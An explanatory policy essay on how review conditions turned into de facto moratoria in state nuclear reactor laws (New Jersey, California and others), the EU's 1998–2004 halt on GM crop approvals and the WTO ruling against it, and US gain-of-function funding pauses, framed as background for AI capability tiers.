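# Conditional Review Regimes That Became De Facto Moratoria in Biosafety and Nuclear Regulation, and What They Imply for AI Capability Tiers

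## How a review condition can become a halt

A conditional review regime allows an activity only after someone has supplied a stated safeguard, demonstration or review and an authority has accepted it. Nuclear regulators and public funders of biological research have used such regimes for decades, and AI companies have begun to use them. Usually some applicants satisfy the condition and others don't. Occasionally nobody satisfies it for years, and the activity stops. This is usually called a de facto moratorium, a period in which applications or projects are waiting and none is approved, although no law forbids the activity.

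Minnesota and New Jersey show the difference between a ban and a condition. Minnesota's ban says the state's utility commission "may not issue a certificate of need" for a new nuclear plant, according to the statute reproduced in Minnesota Legislature's *HF 2002* (2025), a bill to narrow the prohibition. New Jersey's 1973 law "didn't explicitly ban" new plants, as Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* (2026) put it. Instead, it made a state permit conditional on the builder showing a method of radioactive waste disposal approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. No such method was available. The governor's office, in a State of New Jersey press release of April 2026, called the requirement "an outdated standard that cannot be met", and Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear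 moratorium* (2026) said the old law had "practically banned" construction.

New Jersey ended its halt by rewording the condition. According to the law firm Greenbaum, the old text accepted only "disposal" of the waste, and the new one accepts "storage or disposal". Nuclear plants all over the country already store their waste, so the two added words removed the obstacle without anyone having to build anything.

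Minnesota's statute prohibits new nuclear plants outright, so its effect is clear from the text alone, whereas the effect of New Jersey's also depended on the state of waste disposal in the United States. Both are commonly called moratoria. The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) defines the word as "a ban or restriction on nuclear energy" and lists both states under it. *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a guide from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, describes Minnesota's rule as requiring a federally approved disposal site, a condition that does not appear in the text of the prohibition.

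### Some terms

When work is unlawful without a licence, an authority can stop everyone from doing it by withholding licences. A funding pause is weaker because the government stops paying for the work without outlawing it, so anyone with private money may continue. Most American rules on risky biology work through funding, and they have a real effect because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of biomedical research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, where funding rules may not apply.

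Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, is any work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is uncontroversial, but the disputed part could make a pathogen more dangerous to people, for instance by helping a bird flu virus spread between mammals. The term entered public debate in 2011 over two NIH-funded projects on the bird flu virus H5N1. US policies have since used the term narrowly, for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

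Spent fuel is reactor fuel that a plant has used up and removed from the core. It stays radioactive for a very long time. The United States has no operating repository, a deep underground site for permanent disposal, so plants store spent fuel, first in pools of water and later in dry containers. At San Onofre in California, which stopped producing electricity in 2012, more than 1,600 tons of it sit about 100 feet from the Pacific, according to the Office of Representative Mike Levin's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (2026). New Jersey's condition depended entirely on the distinction between storage and disposal.

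A capability tier is a level of AI ability at which a company's policy or a law requires specified safeguards. A safeguard here means any measure that lowers the risk of an activity, such as a containment laboratory, a waste site, protection against theft, or a filter against misuse.

### Four routes from condition to halt

A review condition can stop everything it covers in four ways, and a different party has the power to end the halt in each case.

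**The standard is out of reach.** Suppose a funder will pay for an experiment on a dangerous virus only if the applicant shows that the benefits outweigh the risks. The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers doubt any assessment could settle this reliably, because data are missing, much depends on future events, and people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Others reply that scientists in other fields routinely make such assessments on incomplete data. If the doubters are right, no applicant will pass if the funder insists on proof, but many may if it accepts an informed judgement. The rule could be worded identically in both cases, so its text alone is a poor guide to whether anyone can meet it. Some commentators favour a stricter test, which would allow the work only if no safer method could bring the same public health benefit. That comes close to asking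 the applicant to prove a negative. Whoever writes or interprets the standard can end this kind of halt by relaxing it.

**The safeguard does not exist yet.** Everyone can agree on what would satisfy the condition, but nobody has built it. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, said the old law made builders point to a disposal method that "quite literally, does not exist" (quoted in Kaufman, *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*). Whether such a condition becomes a halt depends largely on whether the applicant can supply the safeguard itself. A university that lacks an adequate containment laboratory can raise the money and build one. A power company cannot build its own repository, because the federal government took on the disposal of spent fuel in the 1980s. The company then has to wait for an agency that loses little by being late.

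**The reviewer is missing or does nothing.** A rule may send applications to a committee that nobody has appointed, or to an office that doesn't process them. The clearest descriptions come from American permits for small mobile phone antennas. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collected companies' complaints about towns that would not process applications until they had written new regulations, and gave no date for writing them. T-Mobile described a place outside Indianapolis where applications had been pending for nearly three years and the authorities would neither approve nor deny them. The FCC did not rule on whether each complaint was true. Without a refusal, an applicant often has nothing to appeal. Whoever can appoint the reviewer can end the halt, as can a court or higher authority with the power to order the reviewer to act.

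**A review condition can become a halt when it requires the consent of people who refuse to give it.** According to NEI, Massachusetts and Maine require a statewide vote before anyone builds a reactor, and Rhode Island and Vermont require the legislature's approval. An applicant could meet every technical requirement and still be blocked by voters or legislators.

In practice the four overlap. Maine requires voter approval, a certificate from its utility commission that the disposal method meets federal standards, and a permanent waste facility in full operation by the time the plant is finished. The lack of a permanent repository is partly the result of another refusal. *Levin unveils strategy to relocate spent fuel at San Onofre nuclear plant* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the government had chosen Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but opposition from state officials and local residents stopped the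 project. People in Nevada who objected to a waste site therefore helped determine whether New Jersey could issue a reactor permit, which New Jersey lawmakers are unlikely to have foreseen in 1973.

### Telling a halt from a slow or quiet review

A de facto moratorium is not announced, and the authority responsible may deny that it exists. The European Communities categorically denied having one when the United States complained to the World Trade Organization that Europe had stopped approving genetically modified crops and foods. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary from the US trade office, the WTO panel found that a general de facto moratorium had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003. The halt was "general" because it covered every application then pending, and "de facto" because no one had formally adopted it,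 according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. Five member states, the European Commission, or both had prevented approvals through their actions and omissions. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* notes that the panel did not rule on whether the approval law itself was lawful, because the complainants had not challenged it. Authorities can halt all approvals by the way they apply a law, even if the law itself is lawful.

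To separate a halt from ordinary delay, the FCC defined de facto moratoria as actions that "effectively halt or suspend the acceptance, processing, or approval of applications" without being express bans. In the agency's view, a delay becomes a de facto moratorium when it lasts so unreasonably or indefinitely long that it discourages companies from filing, or when it prevents them from building certain types of facility. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in August 2020, JD Supra reported.

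Both decisions come down to comparing what went in to the reviewer with what came out, and three counts over a stated period capture most of it:

1. applications waiting at any time in the period;
2. decisions taken, whichever way they went;
3. approvals given.

An activity was under a de facto moratorium if regulators received applications but approved none over a period clearly longer than a normal review takes. The figures below are invented and cover five years of four imaginary regimes in which a review should take about one year.

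| Invented regime | Waiting | Decisions | Approvals | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 0 | A halt |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | No applicants |
| C | 12 | 10 | 2 | A strict review |
| D | 12 | 9 | 0 | A halt, cause uncertain |

Regime C will frustrate applicants, who fail four times out of five, but they can learn from the two successes. Europe after 2003 looks more like C than A, though slower. At a WTO meeting, the United States acknowledged that there had been some approvals but objected that more than 40 applications were still waiting, one of them after more than ten years (WTO, 2008).

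Regime D is hard to classify. It fits the definition, since applications waited and none were approved, but nine refusals in a row might be chance. If its reviewer were exactly as strict as the one in regime C, and each application had an independent one-in-five chance of approval, nine straight refusals would still occur about 13% of the time (0.8 to the ninth power). Thirty straight refusals would occur about once in 800 tries, and it would then be sensible to look for a requirement that nobody can satisfy. Real programmes often handle only a few cases a year, so this doubt can last a long time. The written reasons for the refusals will usually be a better guide than these probabilities to whether the rule can be satisfied.

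In regime B, a row of zeros could mean that nobody wanted to carry out the regulated activity, or that everybody could see that applying was pointless, which is the discouragement the FCC worried about. New Jersey is an example. The governor called its condition a "de facto moratorium", but neither the governor's press release nor Nuclear News mentions a reactor application that was waiting when the law changed. Kaufman offers a rival explanation, noting that New Jersey broke up its monopoly utilities in the late 1990s and that nuclear construction "flatlined" in every state that liberalised its electricity market. The condition would have blocked a reactor, but the counts cannot show whether it ever did. Better evidence would come from neighbouring states without the condition, or from what developers do once it has gone.

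The choice of period can also mislead. If a review normally takes three years, two years without an approval don't show that it has become a halt. A five-year total can hide a halt if the reviewer approved six projects in the first year and none in the next four. A short delay can also be extended repeatedly. AT&T told the FCC about a Florida city that kept extending a "six-month" moratorium until it reached two years. The counts also miss anyone who redesigns a project to fall outside the rule. Not everything that feels like a moratorium to an applicant is one. The FCC's definition excluded fees, even very high ones, and restrictions that still allow another way of building at reasonably comparable cost and effort.

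### Three views, and the cases

There are three views of such episodes. One is that a condition nobody can meet is a ban that its makers never had to declare or defend. Another is that a long wait is right when the safeguard is missing. An opinion piece in The Jersey Vindicator argued roughly this when it complained that New Jersey had opened the door to reactors with its waste problem still unsolved. The third is that hard conditions get safeguards built by giving governments and firms a reason not to put them off.

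People who hold these views differ about values, but they also differ about facts. How much did the rules really stop? Who had the power to end the halt? Would the projects have died of their costs anyway? What did the public gain in safety, and what did it give up? For AI there is the further question of how far a capability tier that calls for a safeguard not yet invented resembles any of the older cases, which in date order are these:

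- **1970s to 2010s:** interruptions in federal reactor licensing, under the Atomic Energy Commission and, from 1975, its successor the NRC.
- **1970s to the present:** state conditions on new reactors. California's was still in force in September 2026, when Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reported that the legislature had passed a bill to study lifting it in part.
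- **October 2014 to December 2017:** the US funding pause on selected gain-of-function research with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
- **From December 2017:** the US health department's review, known as P3CO, of funding for research expected to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.
- **May 2025 to July 2026:** the US suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research, and the policy that followed it, which requires an independent third-party review body (ITPRB) for potential DGOF projects.

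## The view that an unmeetable condition is an undeclared ban

When a legislature bans an activity, its members vote on the record, the government has to defend the law if someone challenges it, and opponents know what they must repeal. A condition that nobody can meet stops the activity just as completely, but critics object that nobody has to answer for it. Officials can truthfully tell an applicant that the application is still open. The lawmakers who wrote the condition may never have intended a halt, and those who did need not admit it. Without an official decision to stop the activity, nobody has to set a date for resuming it or account for what the public loses in the meantime.

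Someone could hold this view and still want the activity stopped, provided a legislature stops it openly. The view is also compatible with strict review, because a regulator who refuses nine applications out of ten, with reasons, can be held to account for each refusal.

Trade lawyers writing about genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe have argued most fully that a condition no one can meet is an undeclared ban, though New Jersey's governor made a similar complaint about the state's nuclear law, as have virologists about the US policy of July 2026. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, describes the European halt as "what amounted to an EC decision to impose a substantive marketing ban". *Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006), a post on a trade law blog, more bluntly calls a moratorium a "ban", whether de facto or de jure. The US government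 objected to the secrecy as well as the result. According to USTR's *U.S. Opening Statement at the Second Substantive Meeting* (2005), Europe let some products advance through its procedure but "allowed no product to reach the point of final decision". The American lawyers called this a "nontransparent change" in the rules and argued that Europe had a duty to publish it.

### How Europe approved a GM crop

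Companies needed approval before they could sell or grow a GM crop in the EU. NCCU, a university in Taiwan, sets out the procedure in a Chinese summary of the trade dispute:

1. A company applies to the authority of one member state, which circulates an assessment to the others.
2. The other states have 60 days to ask for more information or object. If none objects, the first authority must approve the crop.
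3. If there is an objection, the governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, have another 45 days to settle it. If they succeed, the first authority must approve.
4. If the objection stands, the Commission consults a scientific committee, drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of member states. They vote by qualified majority, which gives large countries more weight.
5. If the committee does not support the draft, the Commission must send it without undue delay to the Council, where national ministers have three months to act.
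6. If the ministers do not act in time, the Commission adopts its own draft.

Under the sixth step, deadlock among the governments should have ended in a decision. A few hostile governments could delay a crop's approval but could not block it indefinitely unless the Commission stopped advancing applications.

### The halt from 1998 to 2004

The EU had approved 18 GM plants by the autumn of 1998. It approved the last foods that April and the last live plants, two carnations, that October, according to a chronology in *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004) by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch. By June 1999, 11 applications were waiting, The Independent reported, and a Commission spokesman explained that for a year "it has not been possible to reach a qualified majority". That explains only part of the delay, because the procedure left the final decision to the Commission when there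 was no majority.

According to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999), environment ministers rejected a French and Greek call for a moratorium that month after more than 20 hours of talks, but agreed on tighter rules that would in practice hold up all approvals until a new law was ready, probably not before 2002. These rules had much the same effect as the moratorium the ministers had the authority to declare but rejected.

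Two groups of governments also issued statements, which eu.dk, the Danish parliament's EU information service, reproduces in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg asked the Commission for rules on labelling and traceability, meaning records that follow a GM product through the supply chain. Until the EU adopted them, the five would act to "have any new authorisations for growing and placing on the market suspended". No seed company could satisfy that condition, even by running more field trials, because only the EU could adopt the rules.

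Seven others (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) avoided the word "suspended" and promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach". Their condition was arguably harder to meet, despite the milder wording. They intended to authorise nothing until someone had demonstrated "no adverse effect on the environment and human health", which trials can't do because they can show only that harm is unlikely.

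People involved in the halt explained why it had to stay informal, which is unusually direct evidence for the accountability argument. The Independent reported that France had wanted a declaration "which would stop a member state being exposed to a legal challenge". One diplomat told the newspaper that there would be a moratorium, but that member states "cannot say: 'we are not going to apply the law'".

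The Commission publicly objected to the moratorium but still approved nothing. Its environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, rejected a general suspension and cited a "clear legal obligation" to follow the approval procedure, BioWorld reported. Her successor, Margot Wallström, called the moratorium illegal in July 2000, according to GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*.

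Meanwhile the conditions grew, as ministers from the original five states, meeting in Paris, insisted on rules about liability for environmental damage as well as labelling and traceability, according to BioWorld. The Council later approved the labelling and traceability rules, and David Byrne, the health commissioner, tried to restart the procedure. Just Food's *Byrne GM move blocked by EU member states* reported that six governments stopped him because the European Parliament had not yet voted. Three of the six, Germany, Belgium and Austria, had not signed the five-state declaration.

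Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt-11 genetically modified sweetcorn* reports that the new rules took effect on 18 April 2004. On 19 May the Commission approved Bt11, Syngenta's insect-resistant sweet corn. The member states' committee and the Council had both failed to reach a decision, according to Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends*, so the Commission decided itself. It could have done the same in 1999, but it would have been forcing crops on a union in which 12 of the 15 governments had just signed statements against new approvals.

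The approval covered only imports of the corn, fresh or canned, for ten years, and Europe had allowed imports of Bt11 grain since 1998, according to the press release in Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004). Syngenta then chose not to sell the sweet corn in Europe, as Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all* reported. The trade association EuropaBio refused to count the approval as the end of the moratorium, arguing in Times Higher Education's *EuropaBio Q&A on the WTO trade dispute over genetically modified products* that the moratorium would be over only when every application was moving towards a final decision.

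### What the World Trade Organization decided

The United States, Canada and Argentina had started a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The European Communities, as the EU was then called in trade law, denied the moratorium and argued that a practice based on no formal or informal instrument could not be a "measure" that other countries could challenge, according to Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a paper for the UN's trade and development body. If the panel had accepted this, governments could have protected a halt from challenge by never writing it down. The Communities also argued that the case no longer mattered because approvals had resumed in 2004.

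The panel rejected all three arguments in September 2006. It found a general de facto moratorium and ruled that Europe had breached the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which requires members to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". According to USTR, the panel found undue delay in the handling of 24 of the 27 products the complainants had listed.

Oliva and Zarrilli explain that the panel took undue delay to mean an "unjustifiable loss of time" and cared more about the reason for a delay than its duration. One GM potato had waited more than seven years, but the panel thought the complainants had not shown that the delay was undue.

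According to InforMEA, the panel classed the moratorium as a procedural decision to postpone final decisions, and the duty to base health measures on a risk assessment did not apply to decisions of that kind. The panel never asked whether science justified the moratorium. It also did not rule on the safety of GM crops, the lawfulness of Europe's approval law, or whether the precautionary principle, on which Europe had relied, was a general principle of international law.

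France, Germany, Italy and Greece were among the governments that formally banned particular GM crops after the EU had approved them. The panel treated these bans as health measures and found no risk assessment that supported any of them. Governments therefore needed scientific grounds to ban a single crop openly, which was a harder test than the panel applied to the halt on all crops, which it judged only for delay.

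Sungjoon Cho, a law professor writing for ASIL, questioned the distinction. The panel had accepted that Europe's approval law was a health measure, and the moratorium could be seen as one way of applying it, so the panel could have tested the moratorium against the same scientific requirements. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance* suggests that the panel wanted to avoid casting doubt on approval procedures in general, and predicts that a strict line between substance and procedure won't hold in the long run. The Oakland Institute, a policy think tank, drew a different lesson from the interim ruling. Its *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* stressed that the panel had faulted only the delay, so a moratorium on GM crops might still be justifiable in some circumstances.

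The ruling had little practical force. The panel told Europe to correct the moratorium "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but a month later the two sides agreed to suspend the arbitration. The Office of the US Trade Representative still lists the dispute as pending.

### The defence that Europe was waiting for better rules

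The best reply to the charge of an undeclared ban is that Europe really was improving its rules. Its approval law dated from 1990, public trust was low, and shoppers who wanted to avoid GM food needed labels. On this account, the governments were right to get the labels ready before letting in more crops.

The panel rejected this reply. Europe could take the time it reasonably needed to check a crop against its existing requirements, but the labelling and traceability rules were not yet law, so they could not justify a delay. If Europe thought such safeguards essential, it could have made them conditions of individual approvals. The panel also rejected a second justification, that the science was still developing. It accepted that regulators may be cautious, but only within reasonable limits, since unlimited caution would "swallow the discipline" of finishing on time. Oliva and Zarrilli report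 that incomplete science also did not stop Europe from reaching a decision.

The point about conditions is strong for labelling, since a regulator can easily tell one company to label one product, but weaker for traceability. Grain from many farms passes through elevators, mills and food factories, and a condition on the seed company's approval would not obviously bind all of them. A general law may have been the only practical way to require traceability.

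Other facts also support the defence. Twelve governments signed public statements, so voters could find out who opposed new approvals. The five had also named the condition that would end the halt, and the Commission approved a crop about a month after the rules took effect. Applicants couldn't meet the condition, but the EU could, and eventually it did. This makes "undeclared ban" a little too strong for the European case. Ministers defended the halt at home while their lawyers denied it in Geneva, so the halt mainly lacked legal accountability. The companies had no refusal to contest, and the governments could add to their demands without reopening any formal decision. An enacted two-year suspension that required a vote to extend would have protected shoppers equally well and addressed both complaints.

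### Growing GM crops after 2004

Approvals resumed mostly for import. According to WTO (2010), the EU counted 34 GM products authorised between the panel's creation and December 2010, although the United States complained that there had been none since August. Six EU countries planted GM crops in 2006, but on only about 68,500 hectares, nearly all in Spain. That was less than 0.1% of the 102 million hectares planted worldwide, based on the figures in Oliva and Zarrilli.

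National bans were one reason. MON810, an insect-resistant maize, received consent in August 1998, before the halt. Hungary banned it in 2005, and the EU's food safety authority found no new scientific evidence to justify the ban, according to Parltrack. The same year, the Council voted down a Commission package to lift national restrictions on eight authorised GM organisms, according to CORDIS's *Council's refusal to lift national restrictions casts doubt over GMO rules*. In December 2006, less than three months after the WTO panel published its findings against such bans, only four of the 25 member states supported the Commission's attempt to make Austria lift its own.

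In 2010 the Commission approved one more crop for growing, a starch potato called Amflora, but a European court annulled the approval in 2013. A proposal to let governments ban approved crops on their territory failed in 2012, according to Greens/EFA's *Letter to Commissioner Dalli*, but the EU passed a law allowing such bans in 2015, and more than half the member states used it. In the mid-2020s MON810 was still the only GM crop that European farmers grew commercially. By then governments were arguing over easier rules for gene-edited plants. In a test vote in February 2025, opponents still had a large enough minority to block the proposal, according to Friends of the Earth Europe, but member states later moved it forward, as GMWatch's *EU countries bring deregulation of new GMOs one step closer* reported.

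Governments have openly voted for these later restrictions and defended them by name, and the restrictions have kept GM crops out of most European fields for far longer than the moratorium lasted. People who object to unmeetable conditions because they bypass a vote should therefore not assume that a vote would have rejected a ban.

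## The view that a long halt can be the right result

The objection to undeclared bans concerns how a halt comes about. Even when a legislature votes openly for a halt and names the condition for lifting it, people will still disagree about whether stopping was wise. Some think a very long halt can be right. They argue that while a danger remains unsolved, a rule that makes everyone wait for a solution works as well in its fiftieth year as in its first, and that the length of the wait mainly shows how hard the problem is.

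The case for long halts depends on who bears the burden of proof. Defenders of such halts think a company should have to show that it can control the harm it might do to other people before it goes ahead, rather than those people having to show that it can't. The company collects the profits and knows the technology best, while the people at risk often lack the money and data to prove anything, and some may not have been born yet. This argument suits nuclear waste unusually well because the waste stays radioactive for thousands of years. Wrongly refusing a reactor is therefore easier to reverse than wrongly permitting one, since withdrawing the permit doesn't remove the waste already produced.

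The argument also covers safeguards that the applicant cannot supply. Suppose a town's sewage works is full and only the county can build another. Refusing permits for new houses is hard on the builders, who did nothing wrong, but sewage from the houses would pollute the river. On this view, the town should keep refusing permits until the county builds one, even if that takes decades.

### California's 1976 law

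California has made new reactors wait in this way for 50 years. In *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, an article for the environmental group the Sierra Club, Christie argues that the Atomic Energy Commission had started in the wrong order. It let companies get permits and build at once, promising that a way to dispose of nuclear waste would come soon. Christie argues that California's law corrected this by putting waste disposal first.

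The California legislature passed the law as a milder alternative to Proposition 15, a citizens' initiative on the June 1976 ballot. The law would take effect only if voters rejected the initiative, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Proposition 15 demanded full compensation for accident victims and a public affirmation by the legislature that every aspect of nuclear power was safe. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (2011) reports that supporters said it merely imposed appropriate safety restrictions, while opponents called it a "thinly-disguised moratorium". Voters rejected it, so the legislature's law took effect.

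*Section 25524.2* of the California Public Resources Code (2019) bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new fission plant until the Commission finds that there is "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The responsible federal agency must also have approved the method. Disposal means "permanent and terminal disposition", so the pools and dry containers that hold spent fuel today do not count. The section exempts four reactors, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre.

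The commission's finding would not immediately end the halt. The commission must report it to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject the finding by majority vote and give its reasons. If a house does so, the commission reconsiders. If it reaches the same conclusion, the legislature can block the finding again only if both houses pass a statute.

Approval of a demonstrated disposal method could satisfy the condition before any repository opened, because no disposal facility has to be available when the commission makes its finding. The condition is therefore less strict than people often suppose. Penn, for example, describes the law as a prohibition until the federal government finds a place to store spent fuel permanently. The commission must keep processing applications during the halt, although it cannot grant them. A companion section adds a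 similar condition about reprocessing (recovering usable material from spent fuel) and requires adequate interim storage for each plant.

### Yucca Mountain

The commission has never made the finding. The NRC has never found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists either, according to *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications.

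Congress tried to solve the problem with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which set up a programme to build repositories. The federal government was supposed to start accepting spent fuel by 1998. According to NEI, Congress ordered a study of Yucca Mountain in 1987, the government designated it the sole repository site in 2002, and Congress withdrew the funding in 2011 because Nevada still objected.

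The California committee blames the delay on more than Nevada's opposition. It also lists technical and legal challenges, poor management, licensing delays, rising costs and persistent weaknesses in quality assurance. These other causes matter for the burden-of-proof argument because, if local opposition were the only obstacle, California would have been waiting on Nevada's politics, and the delay would be little evidence of whether disposal is dangerous. The technical problems give defenders of the halt a better case that disposal is unsolved, though much of the committee's list concerns management.

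Congress nearly ended California's halt in 1982. Senator McClure proposed an amendment declaring that the new Act itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology, which would have let a federal plan substitute for a working disposal method. The Senate adopted the amendment without debate, but the House left it out. Representative Ottinger, who managed the bill in the House, explained that the House wanted "to insure that there be no preemption", meaning that federal law would not override the states. The government missed its deadline sixteen years later, so in this case the people who insisted on waiting for more than a promise were right to distrust it.

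### The 1983 ruling

Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison challenged the law in 1978. A district court struck it down, an appeals court reversed that decision, and in April 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the law.

The case depended on how Congress had divided authority over nuclear power. The federal government had complete control over safety, but states could decide whether they needed more power plants, which types to license and what customers should pay. A state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns falls squarely within the prohibited field", the Court said. It would also contradict the NRC, which in 1977 had refused an environmental group's request to stop licensing reactors until it had established that permanent disposal was possible. The agency cited progress towards disposal sites and the availability of interim storage. In 2012, however, it paused final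 licensing decisions over the waste question.

California therefore defended its law on economic grounds:

1. Reactors produce spent fuel continuously, and their owners had built storage pools for short stays.
2. Without permanent disposal, the pools fill up. A state assembly committee called this a "clog" in the fuel cycle.
3. The owners might then face large, unpredictable bills or have to shut their reactors.
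4. New reactors were therefore a bad risk for the state and its electricity customers until the federal government settled on a disposal method.

This was plausible because about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel had accumulated by then, and forecasters expected some 72,000 by 2000. The utilities objected that the law did not address the cost of the chosen disposal method. The Court replied that nobody could estimate the cost until the government chose a method. The utilities also pointed to the safety language in Proposition 15, but the Court answered that voters had rejected that proposition.

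The justices declined to look for California's true motive. They said that legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and that a state could block reactors anyway by refusing them one at a time on economic grounds. *PG&E and Silkwood*, a law journal article, describes the state's concern more sceptically, as "ostensibly" economic.

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed with the result but thought states should be free to refuse reactors out of fear of a meltdown. Blackmun noted that the NRC evaluates the dangers of nuclear power but doesn't weigh them against the risks and costs of the alternatives. If states could not make that comparison either, the utility that wanted to build would decide.

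Defenders of the law mostly argue in public that the waste is dangerous, but the law survived because California told the courts that its concern was money. This is awkward for them because money is a weaker reason than safety for a halt with no end date. A company could offer to carry the financial risk and set funds aside, although the 1976 section has no provision for such an offer. No fund can compensate people harmed by a leak thousands of years from now.

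Most of the complaint about undeclared bans does not apply to this law. The legislature wrote the halt into a statute, named the body that can lift it and kept a vote for itself. Companies could also challenge it in court without first being refused a permit. The appeals court found that neither utility had an application pending, but the Supreme Court let the challenge to the waste-disposal condition proceed because planning and building a reactor took 12 to 14 years. PG&E had spent at least $10 million before giving notice that it intended to apply.

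The lack of applications does not show that the law had no effect. The district court had found that the law made further nuclear investment "an unreasonable risk" and that the utilities would revive their plans if it were struck down. In 1979 another district court heard a case brought by a nuclear engineer who had lost his job when a company abandoned a proposed plant. That court concluded that the statute had imposed a "de facto moratorium", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Pacific Legal Found. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Dev. Comm'n*. The appeals court later reversed the ruling in the engineer's favor because it found that he had no right to sue.

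### Laws in other states

California and seven other states had effectively barred new reactors by April 1983, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court upholds state A-plant bans*. NEI also counts eight states with restrictions in 2026, but they are not the same eight, since Minnesota's ban dates from 1994. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* counts 14 states that have adopted restrictions at some point, which matches NEI's eight plus the six it lists as having repealed theirs.

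The remaining laws have little in common. The table follows NEI except for California and Minnesota, where it follows the statutes.

| State | What a new reactor needs |
|---|---|
| California | Demonstrated and federally approved waste disposal, reprocessing technology, and interim storage |
| Oregon | A federal repository and approval in a statewide vote |
| Maine | A statewide vote, certified waste disposal, and a working disposal facility by the time the plant is finished |
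| Massachusetts | A statewide vote, then certification by both houses of a disposal pathway, an emergency plan and a decommissioning strategy |
| Hawaii | A two-thirds vote in both houses |
| Rhode Island | The legislature's approval |
| Vermont | The legislature's approval |
| Minnesota | A change in the law, because the ban has no condition to meet |

The argument for waiting for a solution to the waste problem fits only the first four states. In three of those, voters could still refuse a reactor even if a repository were working. Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont could approve or refuse a reactor whether or not the government has solved the waste problem.

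Wisconsin repealed its restrictions in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance dates Illinois's repeal to 2025, while NEI and Nuclear News date it to 2026, possibly because legislators passed the bill in one year and the governor signed it in the next. New Jersey followed in April 2026. NEI calls all six full repeals, although New Jersey only reworded its waste condition to accept storage.

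Two other states have only partly loosened their rules. In 2022, Connecticut allowed new construction at its existing Millstone plant, and in 2025 it let other communities vote to host advanced reactors. New York still restricts construction in Nassau and Suffolk counties, on Long Island, and in parts of Queens.

The United States still had no permanent repository when these states acted. Their reasons had more to do with electricity. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) attributes the new interest in Democratic-led states to surging demand and shrinking federal money for renewables. *New England not likely to see nuclear power revival any time soon* (Moritz, 2026) reports that many leaders in New England, where four of the eight remaining states are, also want nuclear power despite the obstacles.

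When demand for electricity rises, people lose more by waiting for new reactors, though spent fuel is no safer. Critics of the old laws think a rule should take that loss into account. A strict defender of the burden of proof would reply that the rule is meant for times of high demand, because nobody would build reactors without demand for them.

### What became of AB 2647

California considered two exemptions in 2026. AB 1757 would have opened the state to small modular reactors, but an Assembly committee killed it in April. The other bill, AB 2647, came from Democratic Assemblymember Lisa Calderon and a Republican colleague. It would have let California approve reactor technologies that the federal government had licensed since 2005, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026).

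Environmental groups including Sierra Club California and the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the exemption would allow conventional reactors as well as small and advanced ones, Davis Vanguard (2026) reported. Days before the committee hearing, Calderon replaced the exemption with a study. The Assembly gave the revised bill final approval by 71 votes to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

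The 1976 law therefore remains in force. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026) requires the Energy Commission to assess the potential of new nuclear plants by 1 January 2028 and recommend changes to state law, including the 1976 sections. After Calderon turned the bill into a study, opponents said its terms would bias the assessment and allowed too little time. The senate committee agreed that the deadline was too short and that the study should cover the cost of keeping nuclear fuel secure. The final act gives the commission six more months and requires it to consider those costs.

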